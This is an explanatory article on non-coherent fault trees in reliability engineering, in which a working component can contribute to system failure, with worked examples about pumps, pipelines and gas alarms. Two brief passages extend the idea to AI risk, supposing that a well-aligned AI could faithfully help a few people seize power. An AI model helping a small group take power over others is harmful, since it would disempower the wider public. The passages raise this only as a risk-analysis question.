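# Non-coherent failure structures: when a working component raises the risk of system failure

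## Fault trees and what makes a system coherent

Reliability engineers study how systems fail and estimate how likely failure is from what they know about the parts. Most of their models assume that a broken part never helps the system. Engineers call a system coherent if this assumption holds. In at least one situation, a non-coherent system fails because a part works as intended, and would have survived if that part had been broken.

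The fault tree is the usual tool for describing how failures combine. This diagram traces one unwanted event down through logic gates to the component states that cause it. According to Andrews and Lunt's *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, Watson, an engineer at Bell Telephone Labs, devised the fault tree in the early 1960s while working on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile.

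### A tree with two pumps

The top event of a fault tree is the failure that the analyst wants to explain, such as an explosion or a safety system that does not respond. The basic events at the bottom are component failures that the analyst does not break down further. A good label gives the part and the way it fails ("valve stuck closed"), because a valve stuck open may have quite different effects. Each tree covers one top event, so a single plant can need several trees.

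Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs when all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs when at least one input occurs. A NOT gate has a single input, and its output occurs when that input does not. Some other gates, such as a voting gate for "at least two of these three", are shorthand for a combination of AND, OR and NOT. The priority AND gate is not, because its output occurs only if all of its inputs occur in a set order, which AND, OR and NOT cannot express.

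Suppose two pumps fill a tank through one valve, and either pump alone delivers enough water. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the subject, use a reactor's water supply with this layout as a teaching example. The tree is:

```
No water reaches the tank  (top event)
└── OR
    ├── C: valve stuck closed
    └── AND
        ├── A: first pump does not run
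        └── B: second pump does not run
```

A plain letter means that the component has failed, and NOT A means that the first pump is working. To calculate with the tree, give each component a number, 1 for failed and 0 for working, and do the same for the system. The structure function, φ, is the rule that gives the system's state from the states of its components. Here it is

φ(a, b, c) = c OR (a AND b) = c + ab − abc.

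The second form uses ordinary arithmetic, with AND written as multiplication and "x OR y" as x + y − xy. With one pump down and everything else working, φ(1, 0, 0) = 0, so the tank still fills. With both pumps down, φ(1, 1, 0) = 1. With only the valve stuck, φ(0, 0, 1) = 1.

Very different systems can share a structure function. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies the same one to the "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where people watching an underwater camera online can ring for a lock to open when fish are waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the lock operator both fail to act.

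### Relevance and monotonicity

The list x gives the states of all the components. The system's state is φ(1ᵢ, x) when component i has failed and φ(0ᵢ, x) when it is working, with the other components as in x in both cases. A system is coherent if it meets two conditions.

- **Relevance:** for every component i there is at least one x for which φ(1ᵢ, x) ≠ φ(0ᵢ, x). In words, every component makes a difference in some situation. The first pump does so when the second pump is down and the valve is open.
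- **Monotonicity:** φ(1ᵢ, x) ≥ φ(0ᵢ, x) for every component i and every x. In words, as Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, put it, component failures cannot improve the system's state.

Some authors also require that the system work when every component works and fail when every component has failed. This condition follows from relevance and monotonicity. Relevance implies that, in some situation, one component's state determines whether the system works, so the system works in at least one situation and fails in at least one other. Monotonicity implies that repairing all the failed components in the first situation cannot make the system fail, and that the failure of all the working components in the second cannot make it work.

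Of the two conditions, monotonicity matters more. In the tree A OR (A AND B), the top event occurs exactly when A does, so component B is irrelevant. The analyst can harmlessly delete it, as Esary and Marshall (1963) recommend in *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life* for what they call inessential components. A breach of monotonicity, however, is a real feature of the system, and redrawing the tree will not remove it. From here on, "non-coherent" therefore refers to a breach of monotonicity.

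The original papers differ in notation. Caltais and colleagues use 1 for failed, while Esary and Marshall use 1 for working, as does Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, when defining coherence. Switching between the two turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND. The function for the pair of pumps is ab with 1 for failed, because the flow stops only if both fail, and a + b − ab with 1 for working, because water flows if either pump runs. The monotonicity inequality looks the same in both notations. With 1 for working, it means that a further repair never makes the system worse, which is logically equivalent to what it means with 1 for failed.

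The theory of coherent systems is as old as the fault tree. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961), in *Multi-Component Systems and Structures and Their Reliability*, studied systems that become more likely to work as more of their components work. They generalized work by Moore and Shannon, who had shown how to build highly reliable networks out of unreliable components. Suppose every component works with probability p and the system works with probability h(p). Birnbaum and colleagues proved that, under mild extra assumptions, the graph of h is S-shaped and the system is more reliable than a single component when p is above some critical value, and less reliable when p is below it.

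A system that needs two of its three units to work has reliability h(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the probability that each unit works. Its critical value is one half, above which the system is more reliable than its units and below which it is less reliable. If the units work 90% of the time, the system works 97.2% of the time. Replacing each unit with a two-out-of-three system made of such parts raises the figure to about 99.8%. If the units work only 40% of the time, the system works 35.2% of the time, so the redundancy doesn't help. But h never falls as p rises, because better parts never make a coherent system less reliable.

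### When a second failure helps

In another arrangement, pump A fills a tank, pump B drains it at the same rate, and the top event is a change in the water level. If only A fails, the tank empties, and if only B fails, it overflows. If both fail, the level stays where it is. The top event therefore occurs when exactly one pump has failed, which is the logic of an exclusive-OR gate.

| Pump A (1 = failed) | Pump B (1 = failed) | Level drifts (1 = yes) |
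|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Pump A is down in both the second row and the last. The only difference is that pump B has also failed in the last row, yet the system goes from 1 back to 0, which violates monotonicity. The reverse change is more worrying. When both pumps are down, the level is steady, and a mechanic who repairs B starts to drain the tank.

Esary and Marshall, working at Boeing, found that this kind of reversal undermines engineers' common practice of treating the probability that a system is working at a given time as the probability that it has worked continuously until then. They defined a device as having a "life" if it runs continuously until it fails and stays failed afterwards. They proved that a coherent system has a life if all its components do. The converse also holds under reasonable conditions, so a system that has a life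 must be coherent. The tank does not have a life. If A fails on Monday and B on Tuesday, the system fails and then recovers without repair, so the two probabilities differ.

In terms of the basic gates, the tank's top event is (A AND NOT B) OR (NOT A AND B). It would be natural to conclude that a NOT gate is the mark of a non-coherent system. Jahanian describes looking for negating gates as a quick test, but warns that it is not a universal rule. A voting arrangement shows why. Suppose a safety system fails when at least two of its three sensors, A, B and C, have failed. *Analytic Methods to Calculate Fault Trees with Loops* (2016) includes two ways of writing this logic. One lists the cases separately:

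A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures cause a system to fail. The system is coherent if every component can affect the outcome and no component's failure ever returns a failed system to a working state. A fault tree can contain NOT gates and still describe a coherent system. For example, let A, B and C each stand for the failure of one component, and suppose the system fails when (A AND B AND NOT C) OR (A AND C AND NOT B) OR (B AND C AND NOT A) OR (A AND B AND C) is true. This happens whenever at least two of the three components have failed, so the expression simplifies to (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C). The system is coherent because each component can affect the outcome and a further failure never restores the system.

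It has three NOTs. But look at the cases in which A and B have both failed. One has C working, the other has C failed, and the system is down either way, so the state of C is beside the point and the two cases merge into A AND B. The same step works for the other pairs, and the whole expression shrinks to

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C).

This system is coherent. The NOT gates came from the way somebody wrote the expression. The exclusive-OR has no terms to merge, because that system does not fail when both pumps have failed.

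A fault tree built only from AND and OR gates is monotone because, as Ruijters and Stoelinga observe in *Fault Tree Analysis*, any set of failures that brings the system down still does so when more failures are added. Andrews and Beeson add that this requires every basic event to be a failure. An analyst who labels a basic event "valve closes on command" has put a working state into the tree without drawing a NOT gate.

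### Minimal cut sets and prime implicants

Analysts usually reduce a tree to a list of the combinations that cause the top event. A cut set is a set of component failures that causes the top event while everything outside the set works. A cut set is minimal if every failure in it is necessary. The original water supply has five cut sets: {C}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}. Only {C} and {A, B} are minimal. Two engineers may draw different trees for the same system, but if the trees have the same logic, they have the same minimal cut sets.

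A coherent system fails if and only if all the failures in at least one minimal cut set on this list have occurred. An engineer can use the list to identify the system's weak points, starting with single failures such as the valve.

When a component's working state can contribute to system failure, the list of minimal cut sets no longer fully describes the system. In the tank with the filling and draining pumps, the top event occurs if only A fails or only B fails, so the minimal cut sets are {A} and {B}. An ordinary OR gate has the same minimal cut sets, but its top event also occurs when both components fail. Anyone who had only the list would wrongly conclude that the tank's level drifts when both pumps are down.

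The remedy is to let the combinations include working components. A prime implicant is a minimal set of component states, failed or working, that guarantees the top event whatever the remaining components do. The tank's prime implicants are {A, NOT B} and {NOT A, B}. The three-sensor system's prime implicants are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, which include no working states even though the system's longer expression contains three NOTs.

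This gives a reliable test of coherence, unlike searching for NOT gates. If a system is monotone, no prime implicant can contain a working state, because the system would still be failed if that component failed too. The component's state would therefore be unnecessary, and the set would not be minimal. If a system is not monotone, at least one prime implicant must contain a working state. In a coherent system, the prime implicants are the minimal cut sets. Finding all the prime implicants of a large non-coherent tree takes special methods, because simplifying the expression by the usual rules can miss some.

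### From combinations to probabilities

Write P(A) for the probability that component A has failed. The probability that it is working is then 1 − P(A). If A and B are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails, two rules cover the gates:

- Product rule, for AND: P(A AND B) = P(A) × P(B).
- Sum rule, for OR: P(A OR B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

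The sum rule subtracts the probability that both fail so that this case is not counted twice. When two events cannot happen together, there is nothing to subtract and their probabilities add.

If each pump in the original water supply has a 2% chance of being down, and failures are independent, both pumps are down with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. If the valve has a 0.1% chance of being stuck, the top event has probability 0.001 + 0.0004 − 0.0000004, or just under 0.14%. Without independence, the product rule becomes P(A) × P(B given A), where the second factor is the probability that B has failed given that A has. If both pumps share a power supply, so that the second is down half of the time that the first is, the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is 25 times as high as with independent pumps.

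For the tank with the filling and draining pumps, the two prime implicants cannot both be true at once, so their probabilities add: 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.92%. An ordinary OR gate, which ignores the working states, would give 3.96%, a difference that hardly matters. If each pump were down half the time, the correct answer would be 50%, but the OR gate would give 75%.

Engineers disagree about whether to model non-coherent structures at all. Ruijters and Stoelinga warn that a non-coherent tree often indicates a modeling error. Andrews and Beeson acknowledge the intuition that a system is badly designed if its working parts help it fail, and they grant that NOT gates complicate the analysis and sometimes add no information. But they still hold that for systems with several tasks, an analysis without NOT gates may not be meaningful.

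The second, newer dispute is whether AI risk has a non-coherent structure, and whether better alignment could therefore raise the total risk. An AI system is aligned with a given person or group if it tries to do what they want. A powerful AI might disempower humanity if alignment fails, but it might faithfully help a few people seize power if alignment succeeds. A fault tree of this argument has failed alignment on one branch and working alignment on another, as with the pumps in the tank.

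## The case for leaving working components out of fault trees

Engineers generally leave working components out of fault trees on purpose. According to Jahanian, the original method had no NOT gate, and some early texts treated it as an extension. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) still excludes non-coherent trees at the outset, and Caltais and colleagues (2026) still build the standard fault tree from AND and OR gates alone.

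A gas pipeline that Jahanian uses as an example shows what this habit leaves out. It has four basic events:

- L: the pipe leaks downstream of an isolation valve.
- V: the isolation valve fails to close when a gas detector signals the leak.
- I: an ignition source near the leak ignites.
- R: a relief valve upstream of the isolation valve fails to open.

If the isolation valve stays open, gas collects around the leak and explodes if something ignites it. If the isolation valve closes, pressure builds up behind it, and the relief valve should vent the gas to a safe place. If the relief valve fails, the pipe can burst next to a second, permanent ignition source. The top event is therefore

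explosion = (L AND V AND I) OR (L AND NOT V AND R).

The second combination includes a working isolation valve. If the pipe leaks, the relief valve has failed, and there is no ignition near the leak, then the isolation valve causes the explosion by closing. The explosion would not happen if the valve stuck open.

### The "no miracles" rule

Vesely and colleagues set out the No Miracles Rule in the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*. If a component's normal functioning passes a fault sequence on toward the top event, the analyst must assume that the component functions normally. The analyst must not count on the "miraculous and totally unexpected failure" of some component to stop the sequence. If normal functioning would block the sequence, the analyst must add the faults that would defeat the component.

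*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA's updated edition, repeats the rule almost word for word. Both editions require the analyst to label each event as a fault and state precisely what the fault is and when it occurs. The NASA edition tightens this basic instruction by adding, "Do not mix successes with faults."

In the pipeline example, a closed isolation valve keeps gas away from the ignition source near the leak, so an explosion there requires the valve to fail, and the analyst includes that failure (V) in the tree. On the other branch, closing the valve lets pressure build up. Under the rule, the analyst assumes that the valve closes and includes only the leak and the failed relief valve. The resulting combinations are {L, V, I} and {L, R}.

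An analyst who wrote out the full logic and then deleted NOT V because the valve almost always works would get the same two combinations. This deletion is called the coherent approximation. An analyst who follows the "no miracles" rule in effect makes the same approximation while drawing the tree, but never writes NOT V down, so a reader of the finished tree cannot tell that the valve's success matters.

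The full logic and the reduced logic disagree only when the pipe leaks, both valves fail and nothing ignites the gas at the leak. In the full logic there is no explosion, because pressure never builds up behind the stuck valve, but the reduced logic counts one anyway. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* has a similar example, in which a failed pump cuts off fuel to a failing engine and so prevents an explosion. The best defense of the rule is that a safety analysis should not rely on lucky breakdowns that nobody designed, tested or maintains as protection.

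The rule still allows for some components that do harm by working. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term "command fault" for proper operation at the wrong time or in the wrong place, such as a warhead's arming device that closes too soon because of a false signal. The analyst traces the fault to whatever sent the signal, and the tree needs no NOT gate. The isolation valve's closing is not a command fault, because the valve closes at the right time and on a correct signal.

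### Changing the design

If a working valve can burst a pipe, fixing the pipeline seems more useful than drawing a more elaborate tree. Sharvia and Papadopoulos (2008), in *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis*, describe this as the prevalent advice, although they favor NOT gates themselves. Suppose the designers rebuilt the upstream section to hold the full pressure. A failed relief valve would then do no harm, and {L, V, I} would be the only combination left. The plant would be safer, and an ordinary coherent tree would describe it exactly.

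Redesign would also simplify maintenance, because in a non-coherent system a repair can cause the top event, as with the tank's two pumps. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews advise particular care in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams* when all the failures in a prime implicant are present, since repairing another component could supply the working state that completes it. If a plant's safety depends on mechanics remembering this, a better model won't remove that weakness.

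However, engineers have to find a flaw before they can correct it. The reduced list for the pipeline would show that a leak and a failed relief valve are dangerous together, but not that the closing isolation valve is the reason. Redesign may also be impossible if a system has conflicting tasks.

A NOT gate does not always point to a flaw. Jahanian describes a gas turbine that runs for a few hours a day and has a monitor to shut it down if it spins too fast. A failed monitor can be catastrophic while the turbine is running, but causes only minor delays while the turbine is idle. An analyst may use a NOT gate just to exclude the idle hours.

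### Treating a working part as certain

The probability argument is that good components seldom fail, so leaving out the fact that they work changes the result very little. In one worked example, Stamatelatos and colleagues give a valve a 1 in 10,000 chance of not opening on demand. The valve therefore opens with probability 0.9999, and deleting that factor from a combination raises the combination's probability by only about 0.01%, which is usually far smaller than the uncertainty in the failure rates.

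Deleting NOT V can raise the calculated probability of an explosion but never lower it, because {L, R} occurs whenever {L, NOT V, R} does, and occasionally when it does not. An engineer who wants a safety margin can accept an error in this direction. With all four failure probabilities at 5%, for instance, the calculated probability is 0.262% instead of 0.250%.

Fault tree analysts already accept errors of this kind elsewhere. Under the rare event approximation, they add the probabilities of the combinations and ignore the chance that two occur together. Vesely and colleagues say the result is within about 10% of the true value when each probability is below 0.1, and that any error is on the high side. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the numerical difference between an exclusive-OR gate and an ordinary OR gate generally too small to matter, and they leave exceptions to be handled at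 the calculation stage.

However, working states are not always close to certain. Sharvia and Papadopoulos give the example of an electrical supply, which is much less likely than usual to be working in a storm. Safety studies are often about conditions outside a component's specifications.

The other steps of the calculation can also cancel the caution gained by leaving out working components. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy (2010) tested the standard method of probabilistic safety assessment on a large nuclear-industry model, an event tree that starts from an initial fault and branches on whether each safety system succeeds or fails. Software based on minimal cut sets has no exact way to represent the successes, and relies on what they call "various recipes more or less mathematically justified". They calculated all 181 sequences in the tree exactly and found that the standard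 method gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases.

They caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single model. Their comparison also does not isolate the effect of dropping successes, because the standard method uses the rare event approximation and truncation, which discards combinations with very low probabilities. Truncation underestimates risk. In their illustration, an analyst keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each. The combinations kept add up to 10⁻⁶ and those discarded to 10⁻⁵, so the analyst underestimates the risk roughly tenfold. The small safety margin from deleting working states would not make up for that.

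### Longer analysis and redundant combinations

NOT gates also make more work, because two prime implicants can together imply a third. Under the consensus rule, if A with B causes failure, and NOT A with C causes failure, then B with C causes failure whether or not A occurs. In the pipeline, {L, V, I} and {L, NOT V, R} together imply {L, R, I}. If the pipe leaks, the relief valve has failed and the source near the leak ignites, there is an explosion whether or not the isolation valve closes.

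Jahanian accepts that this is correct but calls it a mathematical implication, not a practical accident scenario. In any real case the isolation valve either closes or sticks, and the first two combinations cover both possibilities. The isolation valve's state would also be known before anyone had to worry about the relief valve. The coherent approximation avoids the extra entry, because {L, R} makes {L, R, I} redundant. In a large tree, an engineer looking for weak points might have to read through many such entries.

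Including working states also slows the arithmetic. To calculate the top event's probability exactly, some programs add the probabilities of all the combinations, subtract those of every pair occurring together, add back those of every three, and so on. When every probability is small, the later terms soon become negligible and the program can stop early. A working state has a probability close to 1, so multiplying by it hardly shrinks a term, and Jahanian warns that the calculation can then take very long to converge.

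*Mathematical foundations of minimal cutsets* (Rauzy, 2001) gives this case some support. The work dealt with a very large non-coherent tree for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Rauzy distinguishes minimal cut sets from prime implicants and argues that minimal cut sets are valuable both for computation and in practice. This supports using the shorter list of minimal cut sets to study a non-coherent system, but it does not show that probabilities calculated from the list are accurate. Epstein and Rauzy later questioned their accuracy.

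Better algorithms have weakened the objection about computing time. Andrews (2001), in *The use of not logic in fault tree analysis*, shows that binary decision diagrams, which represent a tree as a series of yes-or-no questions about its components, overcome some of the difficulties. Including working states also produces extra combinations, but an analyst can set aside those that describe no distinct accident. If the tree omits working states, the analyst can't recover them from it later.

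### INHIBIT gates

Some engineers try to avoid the dispute by using an INHIBIT gate, whose output occurs if its single input occurs while a condition holds. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate it with a chemical reaction that goes to completion only if a catalyst is present, and with an O-ring that fails only below a critical temperature.

An INHIBIT gate is attractive because its condition, drawn in an ellipse beside the gate, need not be a fault. NASA's table of symbols includes this gate but no NOT gate. In the pipeline, an engineer could make "leak and failed relief valve" the input and "isolation valve has closed" the condition, and the tree would then contain no visible negation.

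Using an INHIBIT gate would not change the logic, though. Stamatelatos and colleagues define the gate as a special case of AND. Sharvia and Papadopoulos call it a common misconception that the gate can replace NOT, because a condition that stands for a working component is still the negation of that component's failure. Here the gate's output is L AND R AND NOT V, as before. The catalyst and the temperature do not cause this problem unless their opposites appear elsewhere in the tree as failures.

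Representing a negated event as a separate basic event can introduce an error. If the software treats "isolation valve has closed" and "isolation valve fails to close" as independent events, it allows both to be true at once. With every failure probability at 5%, the calculated chance of an explosion is then 0.2494%, which slightly understates the true 0.25%.

### NOT gates in current practice

In a 2025 tutorial, Jahanian introduces the NOT gate under the heading "NOT, a problem", but concedes that analysts cannot always avoid it. When two correct trees have the same logic, Jahanian advises choosing between them by engineering judgment. A simpler tree is easier to check and maintain, a practical one lists combinations that could really happen, and a conservative one may include unrealistic combinations to add a safety margin.

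Software differs as well. The pipeline tree can produce three different lists:

| Treatment of the tree | Combinations listed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simplification, keeping working states | {L, V, I}, {L, NOT V, R} |
| Coherent approximation | {L, V, I}, {L, R} |
| All prime implicants | {L, V, I}, {L, NOT V, R}, {L, R, I} |

According to Jahanian, FaultTree+ simplifies trees using the basic rules of logic, while ITEM ToolKit and ASTRA-3 use binary decision diagrams, from which a program can compute the prime implicants. Some programs always apply the coherent approximation, and others let the user switch it on or off.

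Software vendors include the NOT gate, although the handbooks leave it out. PTC's *NOT Logic Gates*, a software help page, covers the NOT gate and three others that imply negation, and cautions that they typically make a tree non-coherent. PTC's *NOT Gate* illustrates the gate with a road accident in which one car hits another that is behaving properly. Isograph's *Fault Tree Analysis in Reliability Workbench* states that FaultTree+ accepts NOT logic at any level of a tree but makes it optional to keep successes in the results. Depending on that setting, two engineers can enter the same tree in FaultTree+ and get different results, with a working valve shown as part of the accident in only one.

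## The case for including working components

If a working part feeds an accident, someone may be able to prevent the accident by switching that part off. Johnston and Matthews (1983) argue this in *Non-coherent Structure Theory*, a review for the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, and Sharvia and Papadopoulos retell the argument with the example of a damaged oil pipe. Let P mean that the pipe is damaged and S that the oil supply has failed. Oil escapes only while the supply works, so

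leak = P AND NOT S.

An analyst who follows the "no miracles" rule takes the working supply for granted and writes leak = P. This forecasts leaks almost as well as the full expression, provided the supply rarely fails. It is less useful to a designer, because it shows only one way to prevent a leak, which is to protect the pipe. Including the term NOT S shows that cutting off the oil when the pipe breaks would also work, and Sharvia and Papadopoulos suggest an automatic shutoff to do this.

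An engineer can think of closing a tap without algebra, so the argument is stronger for large plants, where software may assemble the tree from descriptions of single components and no engineer has every interaction in mind. Once the shutoff exists, the tree no longer needs the NOT gate. A leak then requires two faults, a damaged pipe and a failed shutoff, so an ordinary coherent tree describes the new design. The usual advice to change the design is therefore sound, but the NOT gate can help an engineer find the change.

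### Failing a part on purpose

Johnston and Matthews also describe a more general remedy. Suppose hazard = NOT A AND B, so B's failure is dangerous only while A works. If B fails, an operator can prevent the hazard by disabling A. They call this state, with both parts down, an "Island of Success". A coherent version of this tree contains only B, so a designer who relied on it would conclude that no remedy exists once B has failed.

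Disabling A on purpose does not conflict with the "no miracles" rule, because the operator is not relying on luck and engineers can test the switch like any other safeguard. *Sull'uso degli alberi di guasto non coerenti nell'analisi dei sistemi* (Contini, Cojazzi and de Cola, 2006) cites an example from a textbook by Bedford and Cooke, in which the loss of two lines in an electricity supply overloads the one that remains. If another component then fails, the system leaves the dangerous state, even though three of its parts are now down.

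In the gas pipeline, forced failure would mean holding the isolation valve open when the pipe leaks and the relief valve has failed. That would prevent the burst, but not an explosion at the leak. The prime implicant {L, R, I} gives the conditions under which neither position of the isolation valve prevents an explosion. An operator deciding what to do with the valve needs to know them, although Jahanian regards this implicant as a mathematical implication and not a practical scenario.

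### A gas alarm with three tasks

Some systems have several tasks, and an analyst may want to know how likely it is that one task succeeds while others fail. Andrews used a gas-detection system to argue that such questions need NOT gates, and Andrews and Beeson describe it in detail. Two detectors watch a confined space for leaks and send their signals to a computer, the logic unit. If either detector signals a leak, the logic unit must do three things: shut down the process through one relay, cut the power to the affected area through a second relay, and warn the operator with a lamp and siren. The basic events are:

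- D1, D2: the first or second detector fails.
- LU: the logic unit fails.
- LS: the lamp and siren fail.
- R1: the shutdown relay fails.
- R2: the power relay fails.

The top event is that gas leaks and the operator gets the warning, but neither the shutdown nor the power isolation takes place. Taking the leak as given, this requires three things at once:

```
operator warned  = NOT LS AND NOT LU AND (NOT D1 OR NOT D2)
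no shutdown      = R1 OR LU OR (D1 AND D2)
no isolation     = R2 OR LU OR (D1 AND D2)
```

A warning can reach the operator only if the logic unit and at least one detector work. That rules out LU and (D1 AND D2) as reasons for the missing shutdown, which leaves R1. By the same reasoning, only R2 can explain the missing isolation. The top event is therefore

R1 AND R2 AND NOT LS AND NOT LU AND (NOT D1 OR NOT D2),

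and its two prime implicants are

{R1, R2, NOT LS, NOT LU, NOT D1} and {R1, R2, NOT LS, NOT LU, NOT D2}.

Each contains two failures and three working parts: the alarm, the logic unit and one of the detectors.

An analyst who may not use NOT cannot write the condition "operator warned", because it consists entirely of working parts. If the analyst leaves it out and combines the other two conditions, the result is three minimal cut sets: {LU}, {D1, D2} and {R1, R2}. The first two are wrong for this top event, because a failed logic unit or the loss of both detectors would also silence the alarm. According to Sharvia and Papadopoulos, Andrews warned that simplifying the tree of a multitasking system can produce misleading "false" cut sets like these.

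If every component has a 5% chance of having failed, the true probability of the top event is about 0.225%, while the list with the false entries gives 5.5%, more than 24 times as much. The analyst can avoid most of this error by working out the full logic before deleting the working states, which leaves only {R1, R2}, with a probability of 0.25%. Andrews's example is therefore a strong objection to leaving successes out while drawing the tree, but a weaker one to using the coherent approximation as a last step.

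### Widening the top event

Now suppose the top event is simply that neither shutdown nor isolation happens, whether or not the operator gets a warning. The first of the three lines drops out and the other two combine to

LU OR (D1 AND D2) OR (R1 AND R2).

The plant loses both protections if the logic unit fails, both detectors fail, or both relays fail. None of these conditions requires a component to be working. The lamp and siren no longer affect the top event, so the analyst can delete them, and the remaining tree is coherent. Its minimal cut sets are the same three as before, including the two that were false for the narrower top event. An analyst who leaves out the warning too early therefore gets the correct cut sets for the broader top event.

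The reason is easiest to see when both relays have failed and the alarm and detectors work:

| Logic unit | Operator warned? | Warned, but no shutdown or isolation | No shutdown or isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Failed | No | 0 | 1 |

If the logic unit fails in this situation, the narrower top event goes from 1 to 0, which looks like an improvement even though the plant still has no protection and now nobody knows about the leak.

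Andrews and Beeson, who use the system to score each component's importance, keep to the narrower top event. They conclude that when repairing the logic unit or the alarm would cause that event, it is vital to deal with the other failures first. With both relays down, this means leaving the operator without a warning. Repairing a relay first may well be sensible, but deliberately leaving the alarm broken makes sense only if a warning would put the operator in more danger.

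The example suggests a general test for a component whose working state appears in a prime implicant. Take every situation in which the outcome is bad when the component works, and ask whether the outcome would be at least as bad if the component had failed. If the answer is always yes, the analyst can add those other outcomes to the top event, and the component no longer causes any non-coherence. In symbols, if W is the wider top event, the test is that

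whenever W(0ᵢ, x) = 1, W(1ᵢ, x) = 1 as well.

This test applies the monotonicity condition from the definition of coherence to all bad outcomes together instead of to one chosen accident. If outcomes have several grades of severity, the analyst has to repeat the test for each grade, with the top event covering all outcomes of that grade or worse.

The words "at least as bad" are essential, because an analyst could make any tree coherent by widening the top event until it covered almost everything. In the pipeline, for instance, the top event could be any gas that escapes without reaching the safe vent. That happens when the pipe leaks and either valve fails, so the expression is L AND (V OR R), which is coherent. But under this definition, a cloud of gas that never ignites counts the same as an explosion. If the analyst counts only explosions, the working valve still causes some explosions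 that a stuck valve would prevent.

The isolation valve therefore causes harm by working, and so does the oil supply that feeds a leak, at least if a leak is worse than an interrupted supply. But the logic unit in the gas-detection system only determines which harm occurs. For AI, the test is whether failed alignment would also be catastrophic in every situation where working alignment is.

Whether a second failure helps or harms can depend on how people rank the outcomes, even when the logic is the same. Sharvia and Papadopoulos analyze a system that calculates its output from the signals of two units. If one unit goes silent, the output is wrong, and if both go silent, there is no output. "Wrong output" is therefore an exclusive-OR of the two failures, and a second failure ends it. They suggest that in a car, braking incorrectly may be better than not braking at all. The second failure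 then makes matters worse, and the wider top event "wrong or missing output" is coherent. For a cockpit instrument the ranking might be reversed, and the second failure would help, because a pilot can ignore a blank display but may trust a wrong reading.

Contini and colleagues give a less clear-cut example. A tank of hazardous substance stands in a containment basin, and its outlet pipe can break inside the basin (B) or outside it (A). A release outside the basin requires A AND NOT B, because after a break inside, the substance no longer reaches the outer section of the pipe. They stress that B does not improve the system by preventing the outside release, because a release inside the basin takes its place. That is true if any release counts as the accident, in which case the top event is A OR B. But the basin is there to catch spills. If the harm that matters is contamination outside the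 basin, a break inside prevents that harm but causes a smaller one.

### Event trees and phased missions

Widening the top event settles whether a working part causes harm, but it does not help an analyst who needs a separate probability for each outcome, which is the purpose of an event tree. Andrews's original top event is one path through such a tree, in which the warning works but shutdown and isolation fail. In another path all three fail, and a safety study may assign that path many more deaths.

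Andrews and Dunnett (2000), in *Event-Tree Analysis Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, examine an event tree for a gas leak on an offshore platform. A detection system should detect the leak, two isolation valves should then limit how much gas can escape, and a blowdown system should release the pressure by sending gas to the flare. Three of the fault trees include the same relay contacts, and the two isolation valves also share solenoids, so the success of one system changes the probability that others succeed. If the systems had no parts in common, the analyst could multiply the probabilities along each path, using 1 − p for the success of a system that fails with probability p. Because they do share parts, the analyst has to join the fault trees for each path into a larger one, with a NOT in front of every system that succeeds.

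Contini and colleagues describe the usual shortcut, in which the software builds the combined tree, deletes any combination in which the same part both works and fails, and applies the coherent approximation to the rest. In Andrews and Dunnett's example, where every component has a 5% chance of having failed, the approximation gives errors of 10.7% to 23.4% for the outcomes that involve successes. With more reliable components, the errors would shrink roughly in proportion. Andrews and Dunnett's stronger argument is that the errors differ between outcomes, which distorts the comparison between risks, so a company might spend its safety budget on the wrong one.

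Phased missions, in which a system passes through several stages, have a similar structure. A spacecraft can fail during landing only if it did not fail during launch. Sharvia and Papadopoulos write system failure in the current phase as A AND NOT P, where A is a failure in the current phase and P is a failure in an earlier one. Suppose launch fails with probability 10%, and the landing system would fail with probability 20% independently of the launch. The chance of losing the craft during landing is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, and the chance of losing it at all is 10% + 18% = 28%. Without the NOT, the analyst would add 10% and 20% to get 30%, counting some craft as lost twice.

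A successful launch determines when the craft is lost, but it does not cause the crash in any useful sense. The wider top event "lost in any phase" is P OR A, which is coherent. Remenyte-Prescott's (2007) doctoral thesis, which develops methods for analyzing phased missions, uses both coherent and non-coherent trees.

### Degraded states and maintenance

A plant can be in many states between full operation and complete failure. Contini, Cojazzi and Renda (2008), in *On the use of non-coherent fault trees in safety and security studies*, point out that these degraded states may deserve study in their own right, because they raise the risk or call for different actions. Contini, Cojazzi and de Cola (2006) describe a detailed example, the electricity network that supplies a reactor's cooling circuits. The network feeds two primary and two secondary pumps, and operators have a different procedure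 for each of several partial failures. In one state of interest, exactly one primary pump is down while both secondary pumps run.

Without NOT gates, the analyst has to draw a new tree for each state and make sure while drawing that nothing in it would also stop the pumps that are supposed to run. Contini and colleagues consider this difficult and prone to error. With NOT gates, the analyst draws one tree for the failure of each pump and combines the four as needed. Their results after 10,000 hours of operation include:

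| State of the pumps | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one has failed | 0.740% |
| One primary has failed, both secondaries work | 0.421% |
| One secondary has failed, both primaries work | 0.210% |
| All four have failed | 0.0033% |

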